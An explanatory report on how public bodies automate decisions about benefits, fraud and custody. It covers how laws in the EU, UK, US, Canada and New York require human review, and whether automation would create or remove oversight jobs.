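# Human oversight of automated public decisions, and whether it would become a larger part of government work

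## How public bodies automate decisions and where people remain

Public bodies use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who gets a benefit, who faces an investigation and who stays in custody. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Decision support is software that gives a score, flag or recommendation to an official, who formally makes the decision. In either case, the agency may employ a reviewer to check individual outputs before or after they take effect, and the law often requires one.

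As software makes more decisions, paid work might shift toward oversight (reviewing, auditing, correcting and governing the systems), or most of it might disappear. The people who check the software's decisions may or may not catch the errors. Both outcomes depend on what kind of software an agency runs and on where in the process a person sees its output.

### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind of automation applies fixed rules. Lawyers and programmers turn a statute into if/then steps, and a computer runs them on each person's data. For Dutch child benefit, a municipality registers a birth, the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, and the bank's computer prepares an application for the parents to check. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) reported in *Automated Discretion* that the computer then decided 77% of cases in 2014. Officials decided the rest, which either carried a fraud tag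 or had a foreign element for which the database lacked the facts. Fixed rules can also support an official's decision instead of making it. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city where caseworkers consult Avola, a rule engine that encodes welfare law, and then decide eligibility themselves.

Data matching compares records about the same person in different databases and flags contradictions or suspicious combinations. Zouridis and colleagues describe a Dutch network called System Risk Indication, in which a national agency linked encrypted files from tax, social security and municipal bodies. The agency passed potential hits to the social affairs ministry, which informed the body that had requested the check. That body could then open an enquiry. A flag gives an official a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence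 of fraud on its own because an error in either database produces the same mismatch.

A statistical risk score estimates how closely a new case resembles past ones. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one to check requests for advances, which new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can make while they wait for their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a machine-learning classifier that assesses each request before payment. The department trained it on past fraudulent claims, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel, and staff review the claimants who score above a threshold. The department's choice of threshold determines how many people wait for a check and how many fraudulent requests go through. In a 2025 answer to Parliament, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, DWP said that this was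 its only machine-learning model in live service at scale, and that it was about three times better than a control group at finding high-risk advances.

Language models are the newest kind of tool. They summarise files, draft documents and sometimes judge cases. Courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun to test a tool that drafts orders and research memos, LAist reported. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists a tool in development at the state's cannabis regulator that comes closer to making decisions. A user uploads a picture of a product's packaging, and an OpenAI model assesses it against the state's ban on packaging that attracts children. The inventory also lists a customised GPT that one California State University campus built to find job applicants who met the minimum qualifications. The university dropped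 it in October 2025. Much of the field evidence on human checking comes from rule-based and statistical tools that predate 2025, and it may not apply to language models, because a person reviewing a drafted order has to check a fluent argument rather than a number.

### One claim, from application to appeal

California's screening of unemployment claims shows where people can act in an automated process. The state's Employment Development Department screens claims with UI Fraud Detect, a Thomson Reuters product, and the California Department of Technology sets out how the process works.

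Before any claim arrives, staff at the department and the vendor write the business rules, tune the models and watch measures such as false positives. They are *over* the loop, meaning that they oversee the system without handling individual cases. A claimant then applies and supplies the first set of facts. Without human intervention, the software cross-matches these facts with outside data sources, produces a risk score and sorts the claim as high, medium or low risk.

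The department reports that staff then review all of the system's output and can ask the claimant for more documents, which gives the claimant a second chance to act. An official who must approve each decision is *in* the loop, while a person who watches a running system and steps in on exceptions is *on* the loop. Dutch income tax comes close to the second arrangement. The computer decides about 90% of 11 million annual returns, and officials handle the ones flagged by built-in fraud-risk rules. Because the software selects the exceptions, an official may never see a bad return that the rules fail to flag.

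An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the software's recommendation, and agencies can make overrides easy or hard. California parole agents get a recommended response level for each parole violation. They can choose another level but must then identify "stabilizing" or "destabilizing" factors that justify the change, an explanation they don't have to write if they accept the recommendation. The corrections department also runs a report on overrides to monitor adherence to the tool. Another California tool predicts rearrest from criminal history, and corrections staff cannot change its automated score. A prisoner who disputes the score must go to the county that reported the criminal record.

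As a last step, an unemployment claimant who is found ineligible can appeal to an administrative law judge, who can overturn the finding. Appeals can correct wrongful refusals, though not everyone who is wrongly refused will appeal. Nobody appeals against a payment, so wrongful payments come to light only if staff review claims that the software passed, or if an auditor or a later data match finds them. An agency that judges its system by successful appeals therefore misses these payments and some of the wrongful refusals.

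Automation bias can undermine human review. It is the tendency to accept an automated output, or to miss what the system fails to flag, with too little independent checking. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, gives the example of Durham police in England. From 2017, custody officers there saw a score that classed suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. The officers made the final decision and frequently followed the score. Their agreement with the score does not prove bias, since they may have followed it when it was right. Evidence of bias would have to include what they did when the score was wrong.

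Selective adherence means following automated advice more readily when it matches one's own prejudices. A caseworker who distrusts claimants from some group might treat a high score as confirmation when it concerns that group but dismiss the same score for others. Such a caseworker would override the system fairly often and so appear independent in the statistics. An override rate, whether high or low, therefore cannot by itself show whether review works.

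### From caseworkers to system designers

Before computers, clerks and caseworkers usually made these decisions. In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and sanctions. They have too many cases and too little time, and general rules never quite fit each person's situation. Lipsky argued that the routines they invent to cope become the policy citizens experience, whatever the legislature intended. Chang and Brewer (2022) add that, in Lipsky's account, dense rules and clients' demands also constrain these officials.

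*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how automation changed officials' work in two Dutch agencies, and covers student grants more fully. The old grants officers knew many of their students and had wide discretion, which they sometimes used badly. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for college, and women could get less than men because they could sew their own clothes. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the step before it, and by the early 1980s officers could only accept or reject what the computer proposed. In practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button". A 1986 law removed this remaining discretion. Clerks typed in forms, the computer decided and printed the decision, and an official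 looked at a case only if the student objected. About ten years later, students began to enter their own data, and the typing jobs started to disappear.

Traffic fines became automated in the same way, but more quickly. From 1990, cameras photographed number plates and computers at a new collection agency issued the fines. A prosecutor saw a case only if the driver appealed.

Bovens and Zouridis sort agencies by how far people take part in individual cases: fully in a street-level bureaucracy, partly in a screen-level one, and not at all in a system-level one. They expected the system-level agency to keep three groups of staff:

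- system designers, with the legal and policy specialists who work alongside them;
- managers who control the production process;
- people who stand between citizens and the system, such as help-desk staff and the lawyers who handle complaints and objections.

The hundreds of case managers are gone. The system's designers still exercise discretion, because they have to decide what a vague term in the statute means before a computer can apply it. The designers of the student grant system had to do this for travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. Such a choice affects every student at once, rather than only one, as a caseworker's error did.

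The Dutch history was an early sign that automation might not create a large corps of reviewers, since officials who approved the computer's proposals were only a stage on the way to having no official involved at all. However, Bovens and Zouridis were tracing discretion rather than headcount, and they confined their argument to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under detailed law. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. They also thought automation came easily where law has an if/then structure and much less easily where it requires officials to weigh interests. That barrier is probably lower now than in 2002, since risk scores and language models do not need a legal rule in if/then form.

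In a 2020 follow-up, Zouridis and colleagues found that the shift was continuing, with a new group of data analysts who look for patterns in the agency's files and have wide discretion of their own. Where officials still decide, software increasingly chooses their cases. In the taxation of small and medium-sized Dutch businesses, for example, an algorithm selects which returns a person sees. But Zouridis and colleagues also cite research that challenges the original thesis. Inspectors with new enforcement software acted strategically to protect their discretion, and Jorna and Wagenaar concluded in a 2007 study that front-line discretion had become hidden more than it had moved upward. Staff who enter a system's data can still influence its output.

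### How widespread the systems are

Several governments now publish registers of the software they use. The UK's register follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect or interact directly with the public. The register held 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By November 2025 it held more than 100, including records for tools for welfare fraud, child maintenance and tax investigation, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports a total of 125 by April 2026. Much of this growth came from documenting tools already in use, because departments had promised to publish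 records by the end of 2025 for all the in-scope tools they had identified by March 2025.

The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the previous year's total as 1,757, less than half as many. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of roughly 2,100. Changes in reporting inflate both estimates of growth. NASA, for example, went from 18 uses to 425 largely because it began to include research projects. Agencies classed 445 of the uses, about 12%, as "high-impact", which makes them subject to testing, monitoring and appeal requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 90 high-impact uses deployed in April 2026, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.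 Some of these help review colonoscopies and breast exams, so not all 90 involve decisions about benefits.

The number of entries is also a poor guide to the volume of decisions. The UK advances model has one record, but DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* fairness assessment reports 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25.

Registers undercount automated decisions, largely because of how an automated decision is defined. A decision counts as automated only if no person is meaningfully involved, so an agency that puts an official at the end of the process can call the system decision support. The ICO observes that many organisations do this. It infers that true automated decision-making is rare because people remain involved, which follows only if their involvement is meaningful. At DWP, a caseworker reviews each claim that the fraud models flag, and on that ground UKAuthority's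 *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that there was "no automated decision making". That description is right if the caseworker checks independently, but the EDPS would treat habitual acceptance of the flag as equivalent to an automated decision. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS recommends that agencies presume a system is automated wherever operators rely heavily on its recommendations. The UK register covers influential tools under either label, but a count of its records cannot show which tools effectively determine the outcome.

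Labels do more damage in the US, where they determine which safeguards apply. Until 2025 agencies had to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Under the current test, a system's output must be the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories and found that 85% of those flagged under the old test kept a high-impact label. Thirty-two lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and for more than half of the 32 the agency said the tool was not the principal basis. A new category holds 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then ruled were not. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, said the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler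 thought the line would be much easier to draw if agencies asked whether a tool is part of the decision at all. Some relabelling looks innocent, as when the Department of Energy took Microsoft's Copilot off its high-impact list.

A government's count of its high-risk automated systems can change even when the systems do not. In 2025 California told its legislature that no state agency used such a system, though CalMatters (2025) pointed to well-known examples. A year later the state reported six. One of them, the prison assessment tool COMPAS, had been in use for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The state's technology department said that this time it had met with the agencies and asked about their systems.

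Self-reported lists will miss informal use. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work on AI in UK public services. Several described council staff secretly putting internal case notes into ChatGPT, and one said their council had over a thousand ChatGPT users a month. A social worker who pastes in a file and relies on the summary lets software shape a decision about a family, with no record for a reviewer or auditor to check.

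## What the law requires of human reviewers

Laws on human review can create very different amounts of work. Some require a person to consider every case before the decision takes effect. Others only require someone to be available when a citizen complains, or a trained employee to watch the system as a whole.

### Three forms of requirement

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) sorts 41 documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and manuals for particular tools, by the principle each one emphasises. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, which software makes alone. Fourteen emphasise an official's discretion to override the software. The other seven require human input to be "meaningful".

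All 20 restrictions on solely automated decisions are passed or proposed laws, and many follow a European model. Kenya and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but protect the people affected. Twelve of the 20 restrictions explicitly let a person request human review after the decision.

Most of the documents about discretion are not laws, and ten of the 14 concern American risk-assessment tools. The company behind COMPAS encouraged staff to override a score when their professional judgment differed. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which scores reports of child neglect, stressed that supervisors had full discretion over which reports to pursue. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them. Documents like these allow officials to disagree with the software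 without requiring anyone to check it.

A 2020 Washington State law, an example of the stricter approach, allows agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". None of the seven documents defines the term precisely, but Green found three recurring elements: the reviewer has the competence and authority to override the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. Green argues that even these rules fail because people cannot reliably do what the rules require.

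The counts show the range of approaches but not how common each one is, because Green searched for documents instead of sampling them and deliberately included material on controversial tools. The survey also predates the final AI Act and the current British and American rules.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit would qualify.

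Software may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Public agencies mostly rely on an authorising law. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list human review among them. A recital does, but recitals guide interpretation and are not binding. A legislature can therefore let an agency run a system like the Dutch child benefit computer without a human reviewing each case.

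An agency without such a law needs a person in the process. Green points out that the word "solely", read literally, takes any decision with even nominal human involvement outside the article. That reading gives agencies a reason to employ someone to approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's privacy regulators rejected it in 2018 guidance, which required oversight that was more than "a token gesture".

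The EU Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained its method only in outline and said that it merely supplied information for lenders' decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

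The ruling makes it harder for an agency to rely on the mere presence of an official at the end of the process, because the test is how much the outcome depends on the score. Even an official without automation bias may draw strongly on an accurate score. However, the Court gave no threshold for "strongly". SCHUFA also involved one organisation that scored and another that decided. The reasoning probably extends to a single agency that does both, though the Court did not have to rule on that. The ruling's effect is less clear when a score only triggers an investigation, as a Dutch System Risk Indication hit did, because an official still has to establish the facts.

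In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also clarify that a company can use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists the three regulations that the Omnibus amends, and the GDPR is not one of them. The rewording would probably affect benefit agencies less than lenders, because agencies rarely make decisions under a contract.

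### The AI Act's duties for providers and deployers

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly concern the decision itself, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the AI system. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. Its strictest rules cover systems with "high-risk" uses, which are listed in an annex. These include assessing people's eligibility for public benefits and various tasks in policing, migration and the courts.

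Article 14 governs what the provider must build. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, so the provider has to supply suitable interfaces and identify any further measures the deployer should take. The person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- interpret its output correctly;
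- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case;
- stop the system safely.

The article also names automation bias as something reviewers should be able to remain aware of, which makes it partly a design problem for the provider. All these requirements apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A welfare office would have to name such people for an eligibility model, monitor the model under the provider's instructions, and suspend it if it appeared to present a serious risk. It would also have to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The office would decide how many overseers to assign. Neither article sets a ratio of reviewers to cases or requires a person to approve each output.

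The law makes an exception for remote biometric identification, which picks people out at a distance by their face or another physical trait. If a camera matches a passer-by to a watch list, at least two trained and competent people with the right authority must separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Public bodies working in these areas are the most likely to use the technology.

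None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a later deadline for public authorities, 2 August 2030, which applies to systems already on the market. Such systems are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but if one is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by that date even if nothing about it has changed. The later deadline does not cover new systems, so a benefits model that first reaches the market in 2028 must comply from the start.

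The exemption for older systems covers all units of the same type and model, not only those already installed. Cuatrecasas explains that if one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, the provider can keep supplying others of the same design. On that reading, an agency could buy an old design in 2029 and run it for a year or so without the Article 14 features.

The EU's AI Act and GDPR apply together, and complying with one does not guarantee compliance with the other. An agency may satisfy the AI Act by having one trained employee monitor a model as it processes 10,000 claims. But that employee takes no part in most of the individual decisions, so those decisions may still be solely automated under the GDPR, in which case the agency would need a law that authorises them.

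### The UK's choice between involvement and safeguards

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test has to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These decisions need either the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a legal basis.

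Most other significant decisions can now be solely automated if the organisation provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A public body can therefore lawfully either involve a person in every decision or let software decide and offer human intervention afterwards.

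The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes what the first option takes. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the result, with discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

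The organisation must arrange human review before it applies the decision to anyone, and should record what the reviewer did. Staff who design the system don't count as reviewers, because they finish their work long before any particular case arrives. Staff who only type in the data don't count either. Ad hoc spot checks are insufficient because the cases nobody checks still have no human involvement. Spot checks are lawful and may be a good way to find faults, but an agency can't use them to claim that its unchecked decisions fall outside the rules.

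The draft has a potentially large gap, because it does not count a system's output as a decision if the system only applies a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. It's hard to know how far this exclusion extends, because the draft also lists determining someone's tax liability as a decision with legal effect, and tax software consists largely of rules that humans set. Depending on how it is read, the exclusion could cover only simple choices like the one about cards, or it could remove many of the oldest and largest government systems from Articles 22A to 22D.

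The guidance was not final as of mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *Technology* page, which tracks guidance in development, gives winter 2026 as the publication date. The previous version stands until then. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September. *AdTech 3.0* (Information Commission's Office, 2026), published on 13 November, still called the guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming" and mentioned a code of practice to follow. The criteria could therefore change, though the definition in the Act will not.

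Parallel rules for the police are weaker in two ways. They cover only decisions with an adverse effect, and they let police omit the Article 22C-style safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that someone reconsiders the decision, with meaningful involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. The test for the intelligence services is weaker still. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore fall outside that definition even if the official who had the opportunity never used it.

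### Impact tests in the United States and Canada

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum from Office of Management and Budget director Russell Vought (2025). It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Unlike under the GDPR, an agency cannot avoid these requirements by adding a human reviewer, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

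An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and carry out periodic human review. People affected must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

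The memo requires agencies to ensure oversight of the system's outputs that is "suitable for high-impact use cases", but it doesn't specify whether a person must approve each output or what powers that person has. It also creates no rights for the public, so a benefit claimant cannot use it to demand a reviewer. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

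Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document compliance or stop using the system. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all its deployed high-impact uses. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no completed independent review. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for either of its remaining high-impact uses.

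Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither answered nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs agents take. Without the updated inventory, nobody outside the department could check whether it had safeguards. It may have had them, and it was working through a partial government shutdown. Even where agencies did report, the inventories mostly show that an agency has a procedure and cannot show whether its reviewers catch errors.

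Canada ties review more directly to individual decisions. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four levels by their likely impact on people and how reversible that impact is. At the two lower levels, software can decide without direct human involvement. In the 2021 text that Green quotes, a decision with high or very high impact needs specific points where a human can intervene, and "the final decision must be made by a human". The Treasury Board, which issues the directive, has since amended it.

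The Canadian rule gives the reviewer clear authority, because the reviewer makes the decision. It has less detail on what the reviewer must do before agreeing with the software. The department also assesses the impact of its own system, and rating it level II instead of level III removes the requirement that a human decide every case.

### Human review and job protection in New York

New York State passed one of the clearest review requirements, then repealed it before it took effect. The LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, would have barred state agencies from using automated systems in benefits, or in other work that materially affects people's rights or welfare, without "continued and operational meaningful human review". The New York State Senate's text of the act's first amendment shows the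 deleted definition, which required reviewers to understand the system's risks and limitations, be trained in its use, and have the power to approve, deny or modify its decisions. These requirements are similar to the British draft criteria, and they would have been set in statute.

The legislature removed the requirement in February 2025. A second act restored part of it in December, within a system of impact assessments, and another amendment repealed that version in February 2026. Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* traces all four enactments and finds that neither version of the human-review duty ever bound an agency. The institute is a think tank that opposes the law's job protections, but the published texts support its account of what the legislature deleted.

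New York's statewide policy on acceptable AI use includes some oversight rules for agencies, but in April 2025 the state comptroller reported that the state had no process for monitoring whether agencies complied with them.

Under the Act, an AI system still may not cause public employees to lose their positions, hours, wages or benefits, and an agency may not transfer duties that its employees currently perform to such a system. The latest amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) extends these protections, which already covered state agencies, schools and universities, to counties, cities, towns and villages. It expires on 1 July 2028. The original Act also banned giving AI future duties that employees would ordinarily perform, but the first amendment removed that ban.

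These protections preserve existing jobs but don't create a duty to oversee anything. They may even prevent a shift toward oversight work. If a county let an AI model decide benefit claims and retrained its caseworkers to check the results at the same pay, nobody would lose a job, but the county would arguably have transferred an existing duty to the model, which the law forbids. The Manhattan Institute also reads the ban this way, but notes that the statute doesn't define its key terms and that no court or agency has interpreted them. The protections don't cover basic automation with predefined rules, and an assistant that drafts letters for a caseworker might fall outside the definition of an AI system because it may not directly affect the public.

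### Which duties grow with the number of decisions

Whether these laws generate much oversight work depends mainly on what triggers the duty.

| Rules | Who reviews | When | Authority | What the workload grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Someone acting for the agency | Before the decision, if the agency wants to stay outside the article; afterwards on request under some exceptions | Real influence over the result | Decisions in the first case, requests in the second |
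| EU AI Act | Trained people whom the deployer assigns; usually two for biometric matches | While the system runs; before anyone acts on a match | Override, reverse or stop | Systems, or biometric matches |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | A trained person with discretion, under the draft guidance | Before the decision applies, or after a challenge | Alter the decision | Decisions or challenges, depending on the option |
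| US M-25-21 | Operators, an independent internal reviewer and appeal staff | Before launch, during use and on appeal | Not specified for individual outputs | High-impact systems and appeals |
| Canada's directive (2021 text) | An official | Before the final decision, at the two higher levels | Makes the decision | Decisions at those levels |
| New York's LOADinG Act | Nobody | No review duty | None | Nothing |

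The number of staff needed for human review depends heavily on what triggers it. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency makes a million decisions a year. If a person spends five minutes on each one, review takes about 83,000 hours, or about 55 full-time staff at 1,500 hours a year. If software makes the decisions and 1% of people ask for a human review that takes half an hour, the agency needs 5,000 hours, or three to four staff. Both arrangements could be lawful in the UK. An agency that wants to save money has a reason to choose the second, and the new British rules make this easier than the old ones did.

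Even when the number of required reviews rises with the number of decisions, the reviews may add little work if the law sets no minimum effort for each one. None of the rules in the table specifies how long a review should take or how many cases one person may handle. The British draft comes closest because it calls for reviewers to take account of the data behind each case, which an official could hardly do in a few seconds. A firm caseload limit would affect staffing more than any current definition of meaningful review.

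### Avoiding the duty by reclassifying the system

Each set of rules depends on a threshold, and the agency or its supplier is usually the first to judge whether a system meets it. Under the GDPR and the UK rules, the easiest way to stay below the threshold is to describe software as decision support. The UK regulator examined this practice in recruitment, through contact with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many said that their tools only supported human decisions. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog that summarised the findings, the regulator's evidence suggested that the tools were in effect making the decisions, often without meaningful human involvement. Benefit agencies face the same legal test as these employers and have the same incentive to think they fall outside it.

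British ministers can also make regulations under Article 22D, subject to Parliament's approval, that declare whether human involvement is meaningful in particular kinds of case. A government could use this power to rule out token review, or to rule that some quick form of approval is enough. The second choice would turn automated decisions into human ones in law without changing what officials do.

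In the US, adding a human reviewer does not by itself change whether a use of AI counts as high-impact, so the dispute is over whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision. Some uses, such as medical diagnosis, are presumed to be high-impact. To overturn that presumption, an official must make a written determination and notify the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

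Around the April 2026 deadline, FedScoop found that the Environmental Protection Agency had changed an AI records-management system from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted it from the minimum practices. The change looks as innocent as the Department of Energy's relabelling of Copilot, since a records system probably doesn't determine anyone's benefits. Veterans Affairs instead retired each of four other uses or moved it back to "pre-deployment". That is closer to the memo's purpose, if the tools really did stop running.

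Under a similar exemption in the EU's AI Act, a system on the high-risk list can avoid the requirements if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human's assessment. A tool that summarises a claimant's file might qualify as preparation, even if the caseworker reads only the summary. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so the requirements would still apply to a personal fraud score on the high-risk list.

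Fixed-rule software often falls outside official definitions of AI without being relabelled. The definition in Vought's memo excludes systems whose behaviour humans define entirely by rules, and the AI Act's definition has a similar limit. An American agency could therefore replace a statistical fraud model with a long list of hand-written rules, refuse the same people, and no longer owe them the human review the memo requires. But Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any automated processing of personal data, however simple, so a European claimant refused by a fixed rule can still invoke it.

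## Whether automation would create or remove oversight work

None of the laws above sets how many reviewers an agency must employ, so the amount of oversight work depends largely on how agencies respond when decisions cost them almost nothing to make. Some economists expect cheap decisions to make human judgement scarce and therefore more valuable. Others expect employers to keep a few overseers, each covering many decisions, and later to automate much of the overseers' work.

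Most of these economists write about whole economies, so applying their arguments to public decisions involves some guesswork. A simple formula for hours of oversight can represent both positions. With plausible numbers, oversight needs less than a third of the staff who used to make the decisions, unless checking a decision takes nearly as long as making it or the number of decisions grows several times over.

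### Why cheap decisions could make judgement scarce

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) distinguishes two effects of technology on those tasks. Displacement happens when a machine takes over a task from people, such as reading a claim form for contradictions. Reinstatement happens when new tasks appear for people, such as investigating the claims that a fraud model flags. In this framework new tasks always raise the demand for labour, but how many appear is an empirical question. In the paper's industry data, employment growth slowed over three decades partly because displacement sped up and reinstatement weakened.

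Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's 2018 work gives a reason to expect the new tasks to involve judgement. It treats judgement as a distinct and costly input, as Gan (2026) notes in *Execution and Evaluation*. A fraud model might predict a 30% chance that a claim is fraudulent, but someone still has to judge whether that justifies making a family wait a month for money. If predictions come to cost almost nothing, an agency will probably use many more of them, which would make people who can judge what to do with them more useful.

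In government, however, one person can often make that judgement once for everybody, so it can be very valuable and still take little staff time. For example, DWP's choice of a threshold for its advances model covers more than a million requests a year.

According to Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement*, whether the remaining work becomes more valuable depends on which tasks the machine takes over. Accounting software removed filing and basic arithmetic, which needed the least expertise, and left clerks with the difficult reconciliations. Over roughly four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% and their numbers fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and pricing that had required training. Their wages fell by 13% while their numbers grew by 175%, since many more people could now do the job. Autor and Thompson found a similar pattern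 across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall.

If a benefits agency's software settles the easy claims and passes on those with foreign income or disputed custody, reviewers will need more expertise than the average caseworker did. If the software does the difficult assessment and a person only confirms that the name matches the documents, the agency can pay reviewers less. So under this theory, the number of overseers tends to fall where oversight becomes more valuable.

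*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the boldest argument that human verification is scarce. It compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automation, but verification depends on human time and experience, so a gap opens between what software can do and what people can afford to check. The paper concludes that the main limit on growth is now "human verification bandwidth", the capacity to check results and take responsibility for them.

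Catalini and colleagues also argue that chat, images and short pieces of code caught on early because users can check them in seconds. A disability decision is much harder to check. The reviewer may have to read several medical reports, and the agency may learn that it was wrong only after an appeal, or never. An agency could use a second AI system to check the first, but Catalini and colleagues think this creates false confidence because both systems can miss the same errors.

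A simpler argument for scarcity does not depend on a theory of growth. As Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate*, software that is right 99% of the time may still need all of its work checked, because nobody knows in advance which 1% is wrong.

None of these arguments is a forecast of more oversight jobs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they expect a growing share of people's work to consist of "AI control", which for them includes auditing and monitoring. They cite factories as a precedent, where manual labour gave way to watching assembly lines, programming robots and responding to breakdowns. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan goes further, predicting that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

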